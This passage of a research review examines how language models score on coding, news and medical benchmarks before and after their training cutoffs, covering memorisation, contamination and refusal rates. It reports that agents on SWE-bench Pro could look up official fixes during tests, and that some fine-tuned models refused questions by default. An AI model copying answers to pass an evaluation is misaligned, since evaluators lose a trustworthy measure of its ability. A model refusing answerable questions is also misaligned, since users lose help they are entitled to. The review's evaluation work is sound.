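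$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 D + \beta_2 G + T\,(\gamma_0 + \gamma_1 D + \gamma_2 G)$$

Here *p* is the chance of passing a test case, *D* is the problem's difficulty and *G* is the logarithm of its GitHub presence. *T* is 0 for pre-cutoff problems and 1 for post-cutoff ones, so the terms in brackets apply only after the cutoff. β₂ describes how success varies with GitHub presence before the cutoff, and γ₂ describes how this relationship changes afterwards. If GPT-4 benefited from solutions in its training data, β₂ should be positive and γ₂ should cancel it out.

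The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds. A chance of 10%, for example, means odds of 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. Roberts and colleagues report their results as odds ratios, which are e raised to the power of the coefficient. Each additional unit of *G* multiplies the odds by this ratio, so a ratio of 1 means no relationship. On problems released before the cutoff, GPT-4's ratio was 1.045 for Codeforces and 1.478 for Project Euler, so its odds of success rose by 4.5% and 47.8% per unit.

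These percentages are easy to misread as percentage points. The table shows what they would mean for a problem that GPT-4 had a 10% chance of getting right. It assumes that *G* is a natural logarithm, so one more unit of *G* means about 2.7 times as many mentions.

| | Odds ratio | Chance with one more unit | Chance with 1,000 times the mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codeforces | 1.045 | 10.4% | 13% |
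| Project Euler | 1.478 | 14% | 62% |

For Codeforces problems released after the cutoff, GPT-4's odds ratio fell to 1.000 (95% confidence interval 0.986 to 1.014), meaning that popular problems were no easier for it than obscure ones of the same difficulty.

Popularity stopped predicting GPT-4's success on Codeforces problems at around the training cutoff, which is better evidence of memorisation than a raw drop in the pass rate. If the problems had simply become harder in late 2021, GPT-4 would have solved fewer of them, but there would be no obvious reason for popularity to stop mattering. If popular problems were simpler in some way that the difficulty rating misses, they should still have been easier for GPT-4 after the cutoff. The change came at about the point where posts about a problem could no longer have reached the training data, as one would expect if those posts had helped.

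One possible objection is that a model that fails nearly every problem leaves no pattern to find. On Codeforces there was still a pattern, because difficulty continued to have a strong effect on GPT-4's results after the cutoff. The objection is right for Project Euler, where neither model solved a single post-cutoff problem. The regression therefore returned a ratio of exactly 1 with an infinitely wide interval, so the loss of significance there is meaningless. Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (*To the Cutoff... and Beyond*, 2024) mark this result as no association "by default" in the slides for a conference talk. They are still fairly sure that GPT-4 had memorised some Project Euler answers, because it could give correct answers that people normally have to write a program to find.

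The Codeforces result has weaknesses too. The regression treats every test case as a separate trial, although the test cases for one program tend to pass or fail together, so the confidence intervals are probably too narrow. When Roberts and colleagues used only the public test cases, the odds ratios hardly changed (1.044 before the cutoff and 0.998 after), but their confidence intervals overlapped. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the ratio fell only from 1.025 to 1.014, and the slides include no conclusion about that drop.

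Two more direct checks for memorisation did not support this view. For problems with many GitHub mentions, the models were no better at recalling titles and were worse at recalling topic labels. Roberts and colleagues suggest that people seldom copy the labels when they post a problem. This could explain why more mentions didn't improve recall of the labels, but it doesn't explain the result for titles.

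### How far GPT-4 fell

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Competition-Level Problems are Effective LLM Evaluators*, measured a very large raw drop on Codeforces. They divided 4,957 problems into three bands by the site's difficulty rating and submitted one GPT-4 program per problem.

| Difficulty band | October 2010 to September 2021 | October 2021 to November 2023 | Cutoff gap |
|---|---|---|---|
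| Easy | 81.42% | 11.73% | −69.69 |
| Medium | 43.72% | 0% | −43.72 |
| Hard | 11.41% | 0% | −11.41 |

Extra attempts widened the gap between old and new problems. With one try at each medium problem, GPT-4 solved about 43% of the old ones and none of the new ones. With five tries, it solved 69% of the old ones at least once but only 3% of the new ones. About 70% of its errors were wrong answers on the first test case, and this share rose for the newer problems. The first test case is usually the example printed in the problem, so GPT-4's programs often failed on an example it had been given.

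Codeforces rates a problem's difficulty by how well contestants did on it at the time. If contestants improved over the years, a rating of 1000 would mean a harder problem in 2022 than in 2012. But that change would be gradual, whereas GPT-4's accuracy is roughly level across a decade of problems and then drops sharply for those released from around September 2021.

A comparison in an appendix accounts for difficulty even better. GPT-4's training data ran to September 2021 and GPT-4-turbo's to April 2023. GPT-4-turbo did slightly worse than GPT-4 on easy problems from before September 2021, but better on problems from between the two cutoffs, which only its training data could have included. Both did badly on problems from after April 2023. Both models were tested on the same problems, so a rise in difficulty can't explain why GPT-4-turbo was behind before September 2021 and ahead between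 the cutoffs. The comparison doesn't show whether GPT-4-turbo had memorised solutions or had learned something more general from recent contests.

Huang and colleagues also compared GPT-4 with DeepSeek-Coder, an open Chinese model for programming. On easy problems from January 2020 to September 2021, GPT-4 scored 73.19% and DeepSeek-Coder 22.67%. On later problems, they scored 11.53% and 12.50% respectively. Huang and colleagues call GPT-4's apparent lead an "evaluation hallucination". That is a little unfair to GPT-4, because DeepSeek-Coder's training data was newer and probably included some of the later problems. DeepSeek-Coder's accuracy on easy problems fell from 32.74% to 9.03% after March 2023.

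They then trained DeepSeek-Coder and a similar model, CodeLlama, on about 70,000 solutions to contest problems from before 2017. Both models improved on problems from that period but not on recent ones. Because the researchers knew what they had added to the training data, they could attribute the improvement to those solutions.

In 2024 Jain, Han and colleagues extended the method to many more models with LiveCodeBench, a benchmark refreshed with new problems from Codeforces and two similar sites, LeetCode and AtCoder. In their original results, DeepSeek's programming models did much worse on LeetCode problems published from September 2023 onwards. The GPT-4 models of the time, whose training data ended before any of the problems came out, stayed fairly steady over the same months, so LeetCode's problems probably had not suddenly become harder for all models. Other researchers have since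 rewritten LiveCodeBench's problems to find out how much such gaps depend on the wording.

### Smaller gaps in newer models

The gaps of 40 or 70 points date from 2023. Huang, Mathai and colleagues, a different group, found much smaller gaps in *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026). Their benchmark, Live-kBench, adds new crashes in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, as an automatic testing system discovers them. The model works as an agent that explores the code, edits it and tries out its changes. The first edition has 534 crashes, which developers fixed between June 2024 and December 2025. The paper splits the crashes at the end of January 2025, the published cutoff of Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

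The first measure of success is whether the model's fix stops the crash. The second is whether another language model judges the fix to have the same structure and logic as the one the kernel's developers wrote. The second measure is more relevant to memorisation, because there are often many ways to stop a crash and a model that has memorised the developers' fix should tend to repeat it. The table gives the results for Gemini 3 Pro.

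| Measure | Fixed before cutoff | Fixed after cutoff | Cutoff gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash stopped, one attempt | 78.4% | 72.2% | −6.3 |
| Same fix as developers, one attempt | 15.6% | 13.0% | −2.6 |
| Crash stopped in any of ten attempts | 92.2% | 88.9% | −3.3 |
| Same fix in any of ten attempts | 33.0% | 26.3% | −6.8 |

The researchers describe the last gap as a 25% advantage for the older bugs, but that figure is relative, and the absolute difference is just under 7 percentage points. The pattern does fit memorisation. With more attempts, the gap in stopped crashes shrinks and the gap in matching fixes grows, as would happen if the model had stored some fixes but retrieved them only occasionally. The older and newer bugs were also similar in the size of the official fix and the parts of the kernel they affected.

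However, these percentages come from small samples (72 of 218 older bugs and 83 of 316 newer ones). With groups of that size, chance alone would produce a gap of about eight points or more, in either direction, in one comparison out of twenty.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an even smaller gap. Its fixes matched the developers' for 13.3% of the older bugs and 11.3% of the newer ones, on average over three attempts. But the January 2025 split is too early for this model, whose training data runs to July, so some of the newer fixes may have been in that data, which would narrow the measured gap.

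*Perish or Flourish* (Lang, Lang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o on 721 LeetCode problems from 2021 to 2025 in four programming languages. Its accuracy in Java was 52.0% on problems from before its cutoff but only 32.8% on later ones. For Scala, the figures were 35.8% and 21.6%. In Haskell and OCaml, accuracy was low throughout and hardly changed. Memorisation would explain this difference well. LeetCode provides no starting templates for Haskell or OCaml, so there are probably far fewer solutions in those languages for a model to memorise. If the drop came only from harder problems, accuracy should have fallen in all four languages.

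This would be a good control if the details were more reliable. Lang and colleagues don't report whether the problems became harder over time. They also give 36.2% as GPT-4o's overall accuracy for Scala in one passage, but for OCaml in the results table. This possible mix-up matters because the argument depends on which languages' scores fell and which languages had low scores.

### Fixes that models reproduced from memory

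The most direct evidence of memorisation comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark with no post-cutoff questions. It consists of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, the model gets a description of a bug or missing feature and the code from before the developers addressed it. The model succeeds if its changes pass hidden tests, many of which the developers wrote for their own fix. OpenAI selected the tasks in 2024 with the help of software engineers, and AI companies widely used the benchmark to announce progress.

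In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives contamination as one reason. To check for it, OpenAI had GPT-5 question its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each task. GPT-5 had the official fix and could try different hints over 15 turns. In the cases that looked most serious, another model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much.

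All three models reproduced details of some tasks or fixes. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash recalled a change to Django, a tool for building websites, that stops usernames from ending in a line break. It gave the exact new rule and the line numbers. GPT-5.2 reproduced another Django fix from part of one sentence of the task description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word from a project called Astropy. This last example is weaker evidence of having memorised a fix, because the official fix deleted that comment. The model could have learned the comment from any earlier copy of Astropy's code.

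A model that can recite a fix on request may still not use it when working on the task. OpenAI's best evidence that a model does use such knowledge is a task whose hidden tests require a parameter called edit_only, which the description does not explicitly request. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had perhaps added such a parameter in version 4.1 or 4.2, which are later than the version in the task. In all, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible.

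OpenAI's other reason was that many of the tests were faulty. Engineers examined 138 tasks that an earlier OpenAI model often failed and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82. Some tests required a function name that the task description didn't mention, and others checked for features it left out. If a model that didn't remember the original fixes failed all 82, it could score at most about 84% on the whole benchmark, and the best score was already 80.9%. A model near the top of the scale could therefore gain more by remembering the original fix than by becoming a better programmer.

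OpenAI does not say how many fixes each model could reproduce or estimate how many points contamination added to the scores. Nor can a cutoff gap be calculated, because all the tasks are older than the models' training cutoffs. The evidence shows that leading models of 2025 had memorised parts of a major test and that this sometimes helped them, but not that most of their 80% scores came from memory.

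### The replacement for SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-bench Pro, which Scale AI had built to the same design but with harder tasks. OpenAI ran the same contamination test on the new benchmark and found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

A model may be able to look up an existing fix instead of recalling it. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation, tested models on the benchmark's 731 public tasks. CAIS found that agents could look up the official fix during a test, either in the project's stored history of changes or on GitHub. It hid the history and blocked access to GitHub, but warns that more capable models may find other ways. A score raised by copying is as misleading as one raised by memorisation. Using post-cutoff tasks does not prevent copying,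 since the fix already exists by the time anyone can turn it into a test.

The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too and withdrew its recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automated review with a final human check found 27.4% broken, and a separate review by software engineers found 34.1%. The faults were much like those in SWE-bench Verified: overly strict tests, descriptions that were misleading or left out requirements, and tests too limited to catch an incomplete fix.

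OpenAI withdrew the recommendation because of these faults, not because of contamination, but the two may be connected. A model that solved every sound task and failed every broken one would score about 70%, so models that reach 80.3% must be passing some of the broken ones. The overly limited tests account for part of this. Good guesses about what the hidden tests require, or remembered or copied fixes, could account for more, but OpenAI's published audit does not separate these explanations. The company now wants experienced software developers to write new tasks for testing models, instead of adapting them from the public history of open-source projects.

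## The view that a drop after the cutoff shows missing or outdated knowledge

A chatbot cannot know who won an election held after its training cutoff. On such questions, a drop after the cutoff is unavoidable, even for a model that has memorised no tests and reasons perfectly. Researchers who take this view therefore care less about the drop than about what the model does when it lacks the answer. Ideally it abstains, but it may make up an answer or give an outdated one.

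Missing knowledge plausibly explains drops on questions about news, sport, company directors and medical guidelines, where the right answer can change while the question stays the same. It has little to do with GPT-4's failures on Codeforces, because a contest problem states nearly everything the programmer needs.

### A news quiz from before and after the cutoff

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), whose rewritten film reviews aiXamine uses, give an early statement of this view in *DecodingTrust*. They argue that a trustworthy model should answer accurately about events in its training data and refuse to answer about events outside it. They count all news from after the cutoff as OOD, however ordinary the wording.

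The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on RealtimeQA, a collection of questions about news from outlets such as CNN and USA Today, which they also used in their experiment with mismatched worked examples. One question asks how many National Guard members went to Washington for Joe Biden's inauguration and offers four numbers. They used all 855 questions from 2020 and 263 from January to March 2023, more than a year after GPT-4's training data mostly ended. In a second round, they added the option "I don't know" and counted that answer as a refusal.

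In the table, accuracy is the share of all questions the model got right. Answered accuracy leaves out the questions it refused.

| Model and options | Accuracy, 2020 | Refused, 2020 | Answered accuracy, 2020 | Accuracy, 2023 | Refused, 2023 | Answered accuracy, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, standard | 73.45% | 15.91% | 87.34% | 44.49% | 35.74% | 69.23% |
| GPT-4, standard | 77.43% | 14.74% | 90.81% | 20.15% | 72.62% | 73.61% |
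| GPT-3.5, with "I don't know" | 69.94% | 13.68% | 81.03% | 32.32% | 50.57% | 65.38% |
| GPT-4, with "I don't know" | 60.82% | 36.73% | 96.12% | 9.51% | 88.97% | 86.21% |

On accuracy alone, GPT-4 looks much worse than its predecessor after the cutoff. Its cutoff gap with the standard options is −57 points, against −29 for GPT-3.5. Most of that difference comes from refusals, because the three measures are linked:

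$$\text{accuracy} = \text{answered accuracy} \times (1 - \text{refusal rate})$$

GPT-4 refused 191 of the 263 questions from 2023 (72.62%) and got 53 of the other 72 right (73.61%), so it answered 20.15% of all the questions correctly. GPT-3.5 refused 94 and got 117 of the other 169 right. On the questions the models answered, accuracy fell by about the same amount after the cutoff, 17 points for GPT-4 and 18 for GPT-3.5.

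The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much of GPT-4's drop came from caution. If GPT-4 had refused only 14.74% of the 2023 questions, as it did for 2020, and had answered the additional questions as accurately as the ones it did answer, it would have scored about 63%. Less accurate answers would then account for about 15 of the 57 lost points, and extra refusals for the other 42. This probably overstates the effect of refusals, because GPT-4 presumably refused the questions it was least likely to get right.

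Wang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 is better than GPT-3.5 at recognising what it doesn't know. Whether that makes it the better model depends on how much a mistake matters. On the 2023 questions, GPT-4 gave 19 wrong answers and GPT-3.5 gave 52, but GPT-3.5 also gave 64 more right ones. GPT-4 therefore scores higher only if a wrong answer loses nearly twice as many points as a right answer earns. That weighting is reasonable for advice about medicines, but not for trivia questions.

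On questions about news from after their training cutoff, both models were right about 70% of the time when they answered, whereas random guessing would get 25% right. The researchers found that the models could readily infer some of the answers, perhaps because the wrong options were implausible or the story had begun before the cutoff. A rule that a model should refuse every question about later events is therefore too strict.

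GPT-4 also answered fewer questions about old news when "I don't know" was an option. On the 2020 questions, it gave 46 fewer wrong answers but also 142 fewer right ones. This lowered its accuracy on those questions by almost 17 points, even though the model's knowledge was the same. GPT-3.5 became less accurate even on the questions it answered.

### Refusals in reasoning models

Since 2023, developers have turned many chatbots into reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, adapted the news test to find out whether this change makes a model less likely to say it does not know an answer. They compared reasoning models with the chatbots they were based on. The older questions came from 2023, within the training period of every model, and the newer ones from August to December 2025, after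 every cutoff. The models had to write their own answers instead of choosing from a list.

The original chatbots refused 24.52% of the post-cutoff questions, models trained to reason by reinforcement learning refused 16.66%, and distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a stronger reasoning model, refused 8.15%. One likely reason reinforcement learning lowers the rate is that it rewards correct answers but not an honest "I don't know", so guessing can only increase the reward.

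Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate written-out reasoning, had the opposite effect. These models refused 77.39% of the post-cutoff questions, which was the best result on those questions alone. But they also refused 73.55% of the questions from 2023 and gave almost no correct answers in either period. The refusals had hardly anything to do with the date of the question, and Kini and colleagues describe this behavior as refusing by default.

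Some of these refusals may not be due to missing knowledge. In another part of the study, the smallest of the fine-tuned models had to judge whether simple actions were morally wrong. It refused every time when the prompt contained no worked examples and never when the prompt contained five. Five examples would probably not resolve uncertainty about morality, so the model may have had trouble with the required answer format.

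Kini and colleagues also measured how far each kind of training had changed the models' responses, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}\left[\log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}\right]$$

Here *P(y)* is the probability that the reasoning model gives response *y*, and *Q(y)* is the probability that the original model does. The average is over the reasoning model's responses, and *D* is zero if the two models behave identically. For the smallest models on the news questions, *D* was about 8 after reinforcement learning, 12 after distillation and 294 after supervised fine-tuning. The last figure is consistent with a wholesale change in behaviour, but the models with small values also became worse at refusing, so the size of the change does little to predict whether refusals will rise or fall.

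The results may not apply to leading chatbots, because the models tested had only 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The averaged groups also differ in model size. The reinforcement-learning group contains only models with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, while the original models go up to 14 billion.

Accuracy was also extremely low, with the original chatbots answering 6.31% of the 2023 questions and 5.22% of the 2025 ones correctly, a cutoff gap of only about −1 point. Answers had to match the official ones exactly, and the prompt told the models to give the exact answer and nothing else, which may have made them less likely to say that they didn't know. A model that gets 94% of the old questions wrong should refuse many of those too. The study shows that post-training can disrupt a model's refusals, but it is a poor measure of how well any of these models could tell old news from new.

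### Medical advice that used to be right

A model can also give an answer that used to be correct. Users are less likely to notice this than an invented answer, because an outdated one agrees with many older pages. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, looked for such answers by comparing successive editions of clinical guidelines. For example, a medical society may recommend one obesity treatment in 2018 and another in 2024, after new drugs reach the market.

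Their benchmark, TempoMed-Bench, has 721 questions, each about a point on which two editions of a guideline differ. A language model found the differences, and another checked them. The options are the current recommendation, the outdated one, two plausible but wrong alternatives, and "I don't know". The table shows what three OpenAI models chose.

| Model | Current | Outdated | Other wrong option | "I don't know" | Invalid answer |
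|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.69% | 15.05% | 2.87% | 2.50% | 8.89% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.11% | 16.85% | 3.06% | 0.00% | 8.98% |
| GPT-4o | 44.95% | 7.59% | 1.67% | 36.67% | 9.12% |

When GPT-5 picked a wrong recommendation, it picked the outdated one 84% of the time, even though only one of the three wrong options was outdated. This is good evidence that old knowledge caused many of the errors. It isn't conclusive, because advice that doctors once followed may be more plausible than wrong advice made up by a language model.

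GPT-4o answered "I don't know" to more than a third of the questions, which makes it look far weaker than the other two, much as GPT-4 did in the news quiz. It was right on about 71% of the rest, almost exactly the same as GPT-4.1.

If missing knowledge began at the training cutoff, accuracy should be roughly level for guidelines published before that date and fall sharply after it. Guan and colleagues found instead that accuracy declined roughly linearly with the year of the current guideline, from 2008 to 2026. They suggest that newer guidelines appear less often in the training data, while people have been citing the older ones for years. Anthropic lists "reliable knowledge" dates separately from training cutoffs, which fits this explanation.

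Because the decline is gradual, a comparison of all older questions with all newer ones will show a drop even if nothing special happens at the cutoff. However, the evidence against a sharp drop is not strong. The benchmark averages fewer than 40 questions for each year of guidelines, and only the last few years fall after a recent model's cutoff, so a moderate drop could easily go unnoticed.

"Outdated" doesn't quite describe what these models know either, because they seem to have learned both editions' recommendations without reliably learning which belongs to which year. When the researchers asked what the older edition had recommended, the models' accuracy was only 25% to 54% of their accuracy on the current edition. A model whose knowledge stopped at some earlier date would do well on the older edition.

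A further experiment supports this. The researchers took guidelines with exactly two editions and asked the models, for each year from 2000 to 2026, whether they agreed with the old recommendation and with the new one. An ideal model would switch from the old to the new in the year of the update. GPT-5 did this in only 3.64% of cases, and in 78.18% its answers followed no coherent pattern. For example, a model might accept a recommendation for one year, reject it for the next and accept it again for the year after.

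### Lower scores on recent medical cases

Guan and colleagues could recognise outdated answers because they had included them among the options. In most before-and-after tests, researchers have only a lower score to go on. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 models on 2,756 cases posted on English and Chinese medical forums since January 2023. In each case, a patient described a problem and at least one verified doctor replied.

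A language model turned the doctors' advice into a list of criteria, about six per case, with weights from −10 to 10. For example, an answer might gain points for identifying norovirus and lose points for wrongly recommending antibiotics. The score is the total weight of the criteria an answer meets, divided by the total of the positive weights, with a minimum of zero. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 39.2%.

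Of the 38 models, 32 scored lower on cases from after their own cutoff than on the full set. (For models with no published cutoff, the researchers used the release date.) The largest drop was about 4 points, for the Chinese model Kimi-K2. But the full set includes the post-cutoff cases, so this difference is smaller than the cutoff gap:

$$\text{post-cutoff score} - \text{full score} = w \times \text{cutoff gap}$$

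Here *w* is the share of cases that predate the cutoff. If half the cases predated Kimi-K2's cutoff, its 4-point drop would correspond to a cutoff gap of about −8 points.

Yan and colleagues attribute the drops to both contamination and obsolete knowledge, but their comparison cannot separate the two. A model that does well on a case from 2023 may have been trained on the forum thread, including the doctor's reply on which the criteria are based, or it may have learned the relevant medicine from other pages written at the time. Both advantages disappear at the same date, so losing either would produce the same drop. The agreement among 32 models doesn't help much, because they answered many of the same cases and would all do worse if the recent ones happened to be harder.

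To test the role of knowledge, Yan and colleagues gave six models medical reference material for the cases from January 2026. The table shows four of the six models.

| Model | All cases | January 2026 cases | January 2026 cases with reference material |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 39.23% | 36.84% | 37.17% |
| Grok 4.1 | 28.28% | 24.21% | 27.39% |
| GLM-4.5 | 22.46% | 16.19% | 20.45% |
| Qwen3-14B | 15.45% | 8.68% | 15.47% |

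Every model improved when given reference material, as we would expect if they had lacked some of the necessary knowledge. Qwen3-14B recovered all the performance it had lost, while GPT-5.2 recovered only about a seventh. This doesn't show that the knowledge was new. Reference material might help just as much with a case from 2023, since a weak model may need to look up facts that have been in textbooks for decades. The researchers don't report that comparison.

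Their analysis of errors also suggests that outdated knowledge plays a limited role. They had GPT-4.1 classify the mistakes in the 100 lowest-scoring cases for each of several leading models. Gaps in knowledge and invented facts each accounted for no more than about 8%. The most common mistake, at 35% to 48%, was failing to fit the advice to the particular patient, such as by ignoring another illness. The cases were chosen for their low scores rather than their recency, so the analysis doesn't directly explain the drop. Still, more recent medical knowledge probably wouldn't fix most of the mistakes.

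### How much web search helps

If a model fails only because it lacks recent facts, giving it a search engine should largely solve the problem, and for simple facts it does. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) collected 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026, such as footballers' clubs, company revenues and warnings on drug labels. They tested GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of three versions of GPT-5.6, with and without OpenAI's web search.

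On open questions such as which club a player belongs to, search raised Luna's accuracy from 23.3% (24 of 103 definite answers) to 93.5% (188 of 201). These figures exclude questions on which Luna abstained, so they correspond to answered accuracy in the news quiz. Luna also gave definite answers to more questions with search.

Luna also judged whether statements were accurate, some containing the current fact and some the outdated one. Search raised its accuracy from 55.7% to 97.5%. Ordinary users may get slightly lower accuracy, because the test prompts ended by requiring a set form of answer that included "cannot verify". In a separate check without search, this requirement reduced the share of false statements that Luna accepted by 17.5 percentage points.

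Search helps less on harder questions. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on questions about fast-changing facts. Many of the questions require the model to combine several pages. Search helped every model, but by very different amounts.

| Model | Without search | With search | Gain in points |
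|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48.6% | 70.1% | 21.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.0% | 64.6% | 30.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.4% | 49.3% | 22.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 15.3% | 17.4% | 2.1 |

GPT-5.4's 70.1% and Luna's 93.5% come from tests of different difficulty, so the large gap doesn't mean that GPT-5.4 is the worse model. Walters and colleagues asked about single facts, such as a player's club, which is usually in the first line of the player's Wikipedia page. Hu and colleagues drew on three sources, one of which consists of questions that its creators had revised until leading models consistently failed. Even the best model scored only 56.2% on those questions with search.

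Medical guidelines are an intermediate case. When Guan and colleagues connected GPT-5 to ToolUniverse, a set of research tools that can search medical papers, its accuracy on current recommendations rose from 79.7% to 85.3%. With another system, Biomni, its accuracy fell to 76.55%. Neither system changed GPT-4.1's accuracy by much more than a point. Search helped GPT-5 most with older editions of the guidelines, where ToolUniverse raised its accuracy by 14 points, though only to 51.87%.

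Web search also changes what a before-and-after test measures. If a model with web access does almost as well on data from after its cutoff as on earlier data, that may show only that it can look things up, including the published answers, as on SWE-bench Pro.

### Outdated answers that survive a search

The remaining errors often occur even when the model has found the right page. To find the cause of a wrong answer, Hu and colleagues first checked whether the model's search results contained the necessary information. They then asked the question again with only the correct pages in the prompt. If the model still failed, they concluded that it couldn't interpret the evidence. If it succeeded, they added the other search results back. If the model then failed, the extra material had evidently misled it.

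For GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two best models, this last kind of error was the main problem. They had found the information they needed but were misled by a conflicting page, which might be out of date or answer a slightly different question, such as who holds a national record instead of the world record. Guan and colleagues describe a similar failure in which the search returned the correct guideline along with other documents that contradicted it.

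Another cause is that models often don't open the pages they find. Luna used search every time it was available, but in 53.6% of cases it answered from the short extracts in the list of results. Walters and colleagues give an example from August 2026. Asked whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal, Luna searched PayPal's website for his name, received 18 results and opened none of them. It answered yes and cited an old article on the site, although Enrique Lores had taken over in March. The wording of the search probably contributed, since searching for Chriss by name tends to return pages about him.

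To see how common this problem is, the researchers gave Luna and six open-model set-ups the same saved search results. Answers based only on extracts were outdated 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it. On sports questions, the open models' extract-only answers were outdated 20.2% of the time. The extracts for these questions contained the player's old club about as often as the new one, so a model that read only the extracts had little basis for choosing between them.

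Opening the page may not fully explain the lower error rate, because models may open pages more often for some kinds of question than for others. But a more direct test also suggests that giving a model the page reduces errors. Gemma 4 31B accepted 14 of 50 outdated statements about players' clubs when it had to find the evidence among search results, but none when the researchers put the relevant Wikipedia page in the prompt.

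Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, improved less. It accepted 16 of 49 outdated statements with search results and 8 of 49 when given the page, but only 1 of 50 with no evidence. Search can evidently make a weak model worse at rejecting outdated statements, perhaps because the results contain text that supports them.

Walters and colleagues then examined how Qwen3-8B chose between a player's old and new clubs. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and researchers can estimate which answer it ranks highest at each one. In this experiment the prompt itself stated the old club, and the player's current Wikipedia page gave the new one. When the model answered wrongly, the new club ranked higher at first in the upper layers, but the old club ranked higher in the last few, so the page had influenced the model but not enough to change its answer. The experiment doesn't prove what causes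 these errors, because the researchers did not alter the layers to see whether the answer changed.

Users also can't rely on a citation as a sign that an answer is current. When the models gave outdated answers to questions that asked for sources, 27 of the 33 relevant citations led to a page that contradicted the answer, compared with 6 of 694 for up-to-date answers. Users who opened the cited page would often discover the mistake.

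Sometimes the official answer is out of date instead. Hu and colleagues checked the official answers by hand before analysing the models' failures. Of the official answers that were wrong, 76% had been correct when recorded, but the facts had since changed. A model that searched the web and found the current answer would have been marked wrong.

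## The view that ability carries over to material released later

Some researchers have looked for a drop in performance after the training cutoff and found none, or none they could distinguish from chance. They take this as a sign that what a chatbot learns from older material also applies to newer material. The case has become stronger since 2023, when GPT-4 solved almost no recent Codeforces problems. Gemini 3 Pro's gap between older and newer Linux crashes was only a few points, and some researchers have found no drop on questions generated from research papers.

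People who say that ability carries over may mean that a model has no cutoff gap. They may also mean that it gets most new questions of a familiar kind right, such as those in next year's edition of a medical exam, or that it can solve a kind of problem for which it has seen no worked solutions. Evidence for one of these claims can be very weak evidence for another. For example, a model that scores 20% on both old and new questions has no gap, but it gets most new questions wrong. One that drops from 95% on old questions to 88% on new ones still does well on new questions despite its gap.

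### Polish medical exams

In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) tested 21 publicly downloadable models on more than 38,000 questions from Polish exams for doctors, dentists, pharmacists and laboratory diagnosticians. The best model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B, scored 87% on the final exam for medical graduates. The pass mark is 56%, though most candidates aim for about 90%, because their rank affects which specialty they can train in.

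These exams suit a before-and-after comparison because their format has stayed the same for years. The researchers plotted each model's scores on the English versions of the medical and dental finals for each edition up to 2026. Scores did not consistently fall after the models' cutoffs. In several cases the 2025 scores were close to the average for 2020 to 2024, and the 2026 scores were not unusual either.

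However, each edition has only 200 questions, so a fall of four or five points could easily go unnoticed. Lasik and colleagues also judged the curves by eye and did not calculate a gap around each model's cutoff.

To check how much a model could have memorised, they then searched the web for the questions in the autumn 2023 medical final and had a language model inspect the best match for each. Of the 194 pages, 169 contained the question, but only 36 also gave the correct answer. On the others, the answers were often behind a paywall. For the specialist exams, which far fewer people take, no page contained both the question and the correct answer.

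These numbers help to explain why the curves are flat. Suppose a model would get 80% of that exam right without any help and had memorised the answers on all 36 pages, about 19% of the total. It would gain less than four points, because it would already have known most of those answers. Even complete memorisation of what was freely available might therefore leave no visible drop. (The search covered only the best match for each question, so more answers may be available elsewhere.)

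Lasik and colleagues also gave six models a contamination quiz, in which a model must pick the original wording of an exam question from several altered versions. A model that does this unusually well probably had the question in its training data. The quiz gives lower and upper estimates of the share of questions that were in a model's training data. The table shows three of the six models.

| Exams | MedGemma 27B | Qwen3.5-35B | Llama 3.3 70B |
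|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 6.6–15.5% | 8.6–9.5% | 17.5–18.0% |
| 2020 | 3.3–12.0% | 5.5–6.0% | 18.5–19.0% |
| 2026 | 4.7–9.5% | 9.6–10.5% | 13.5–18.0% |

Llama 3.3 came out in 2024, so it can't have seen the 2026 exams, yet the quiz estimates its exposure to them at 13.5% or more. Either the quiz gives estimates this high for questions a model has never seen, or the 2026 exams reused older questions, which Lasik and colleagues say happens. Either way, the similar figure for 2015 is little evidence of contamination. But the quiz is too imprecise to rule out a few percentage points of contamination, and it tests exposure to the questions, not the answers.

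The same study gives a reason to interpret the stable scores cautiously. The researchers changed the format of about two thirds of the questions. They replaced the correct option with "none of the answers is correct" in some, and in others they required the model to list every true statement instead of choosing among combinations such as "1 and 2". Qwen3.5-122B scored 77% on the original versions of these questions and 47% on the altered ones.

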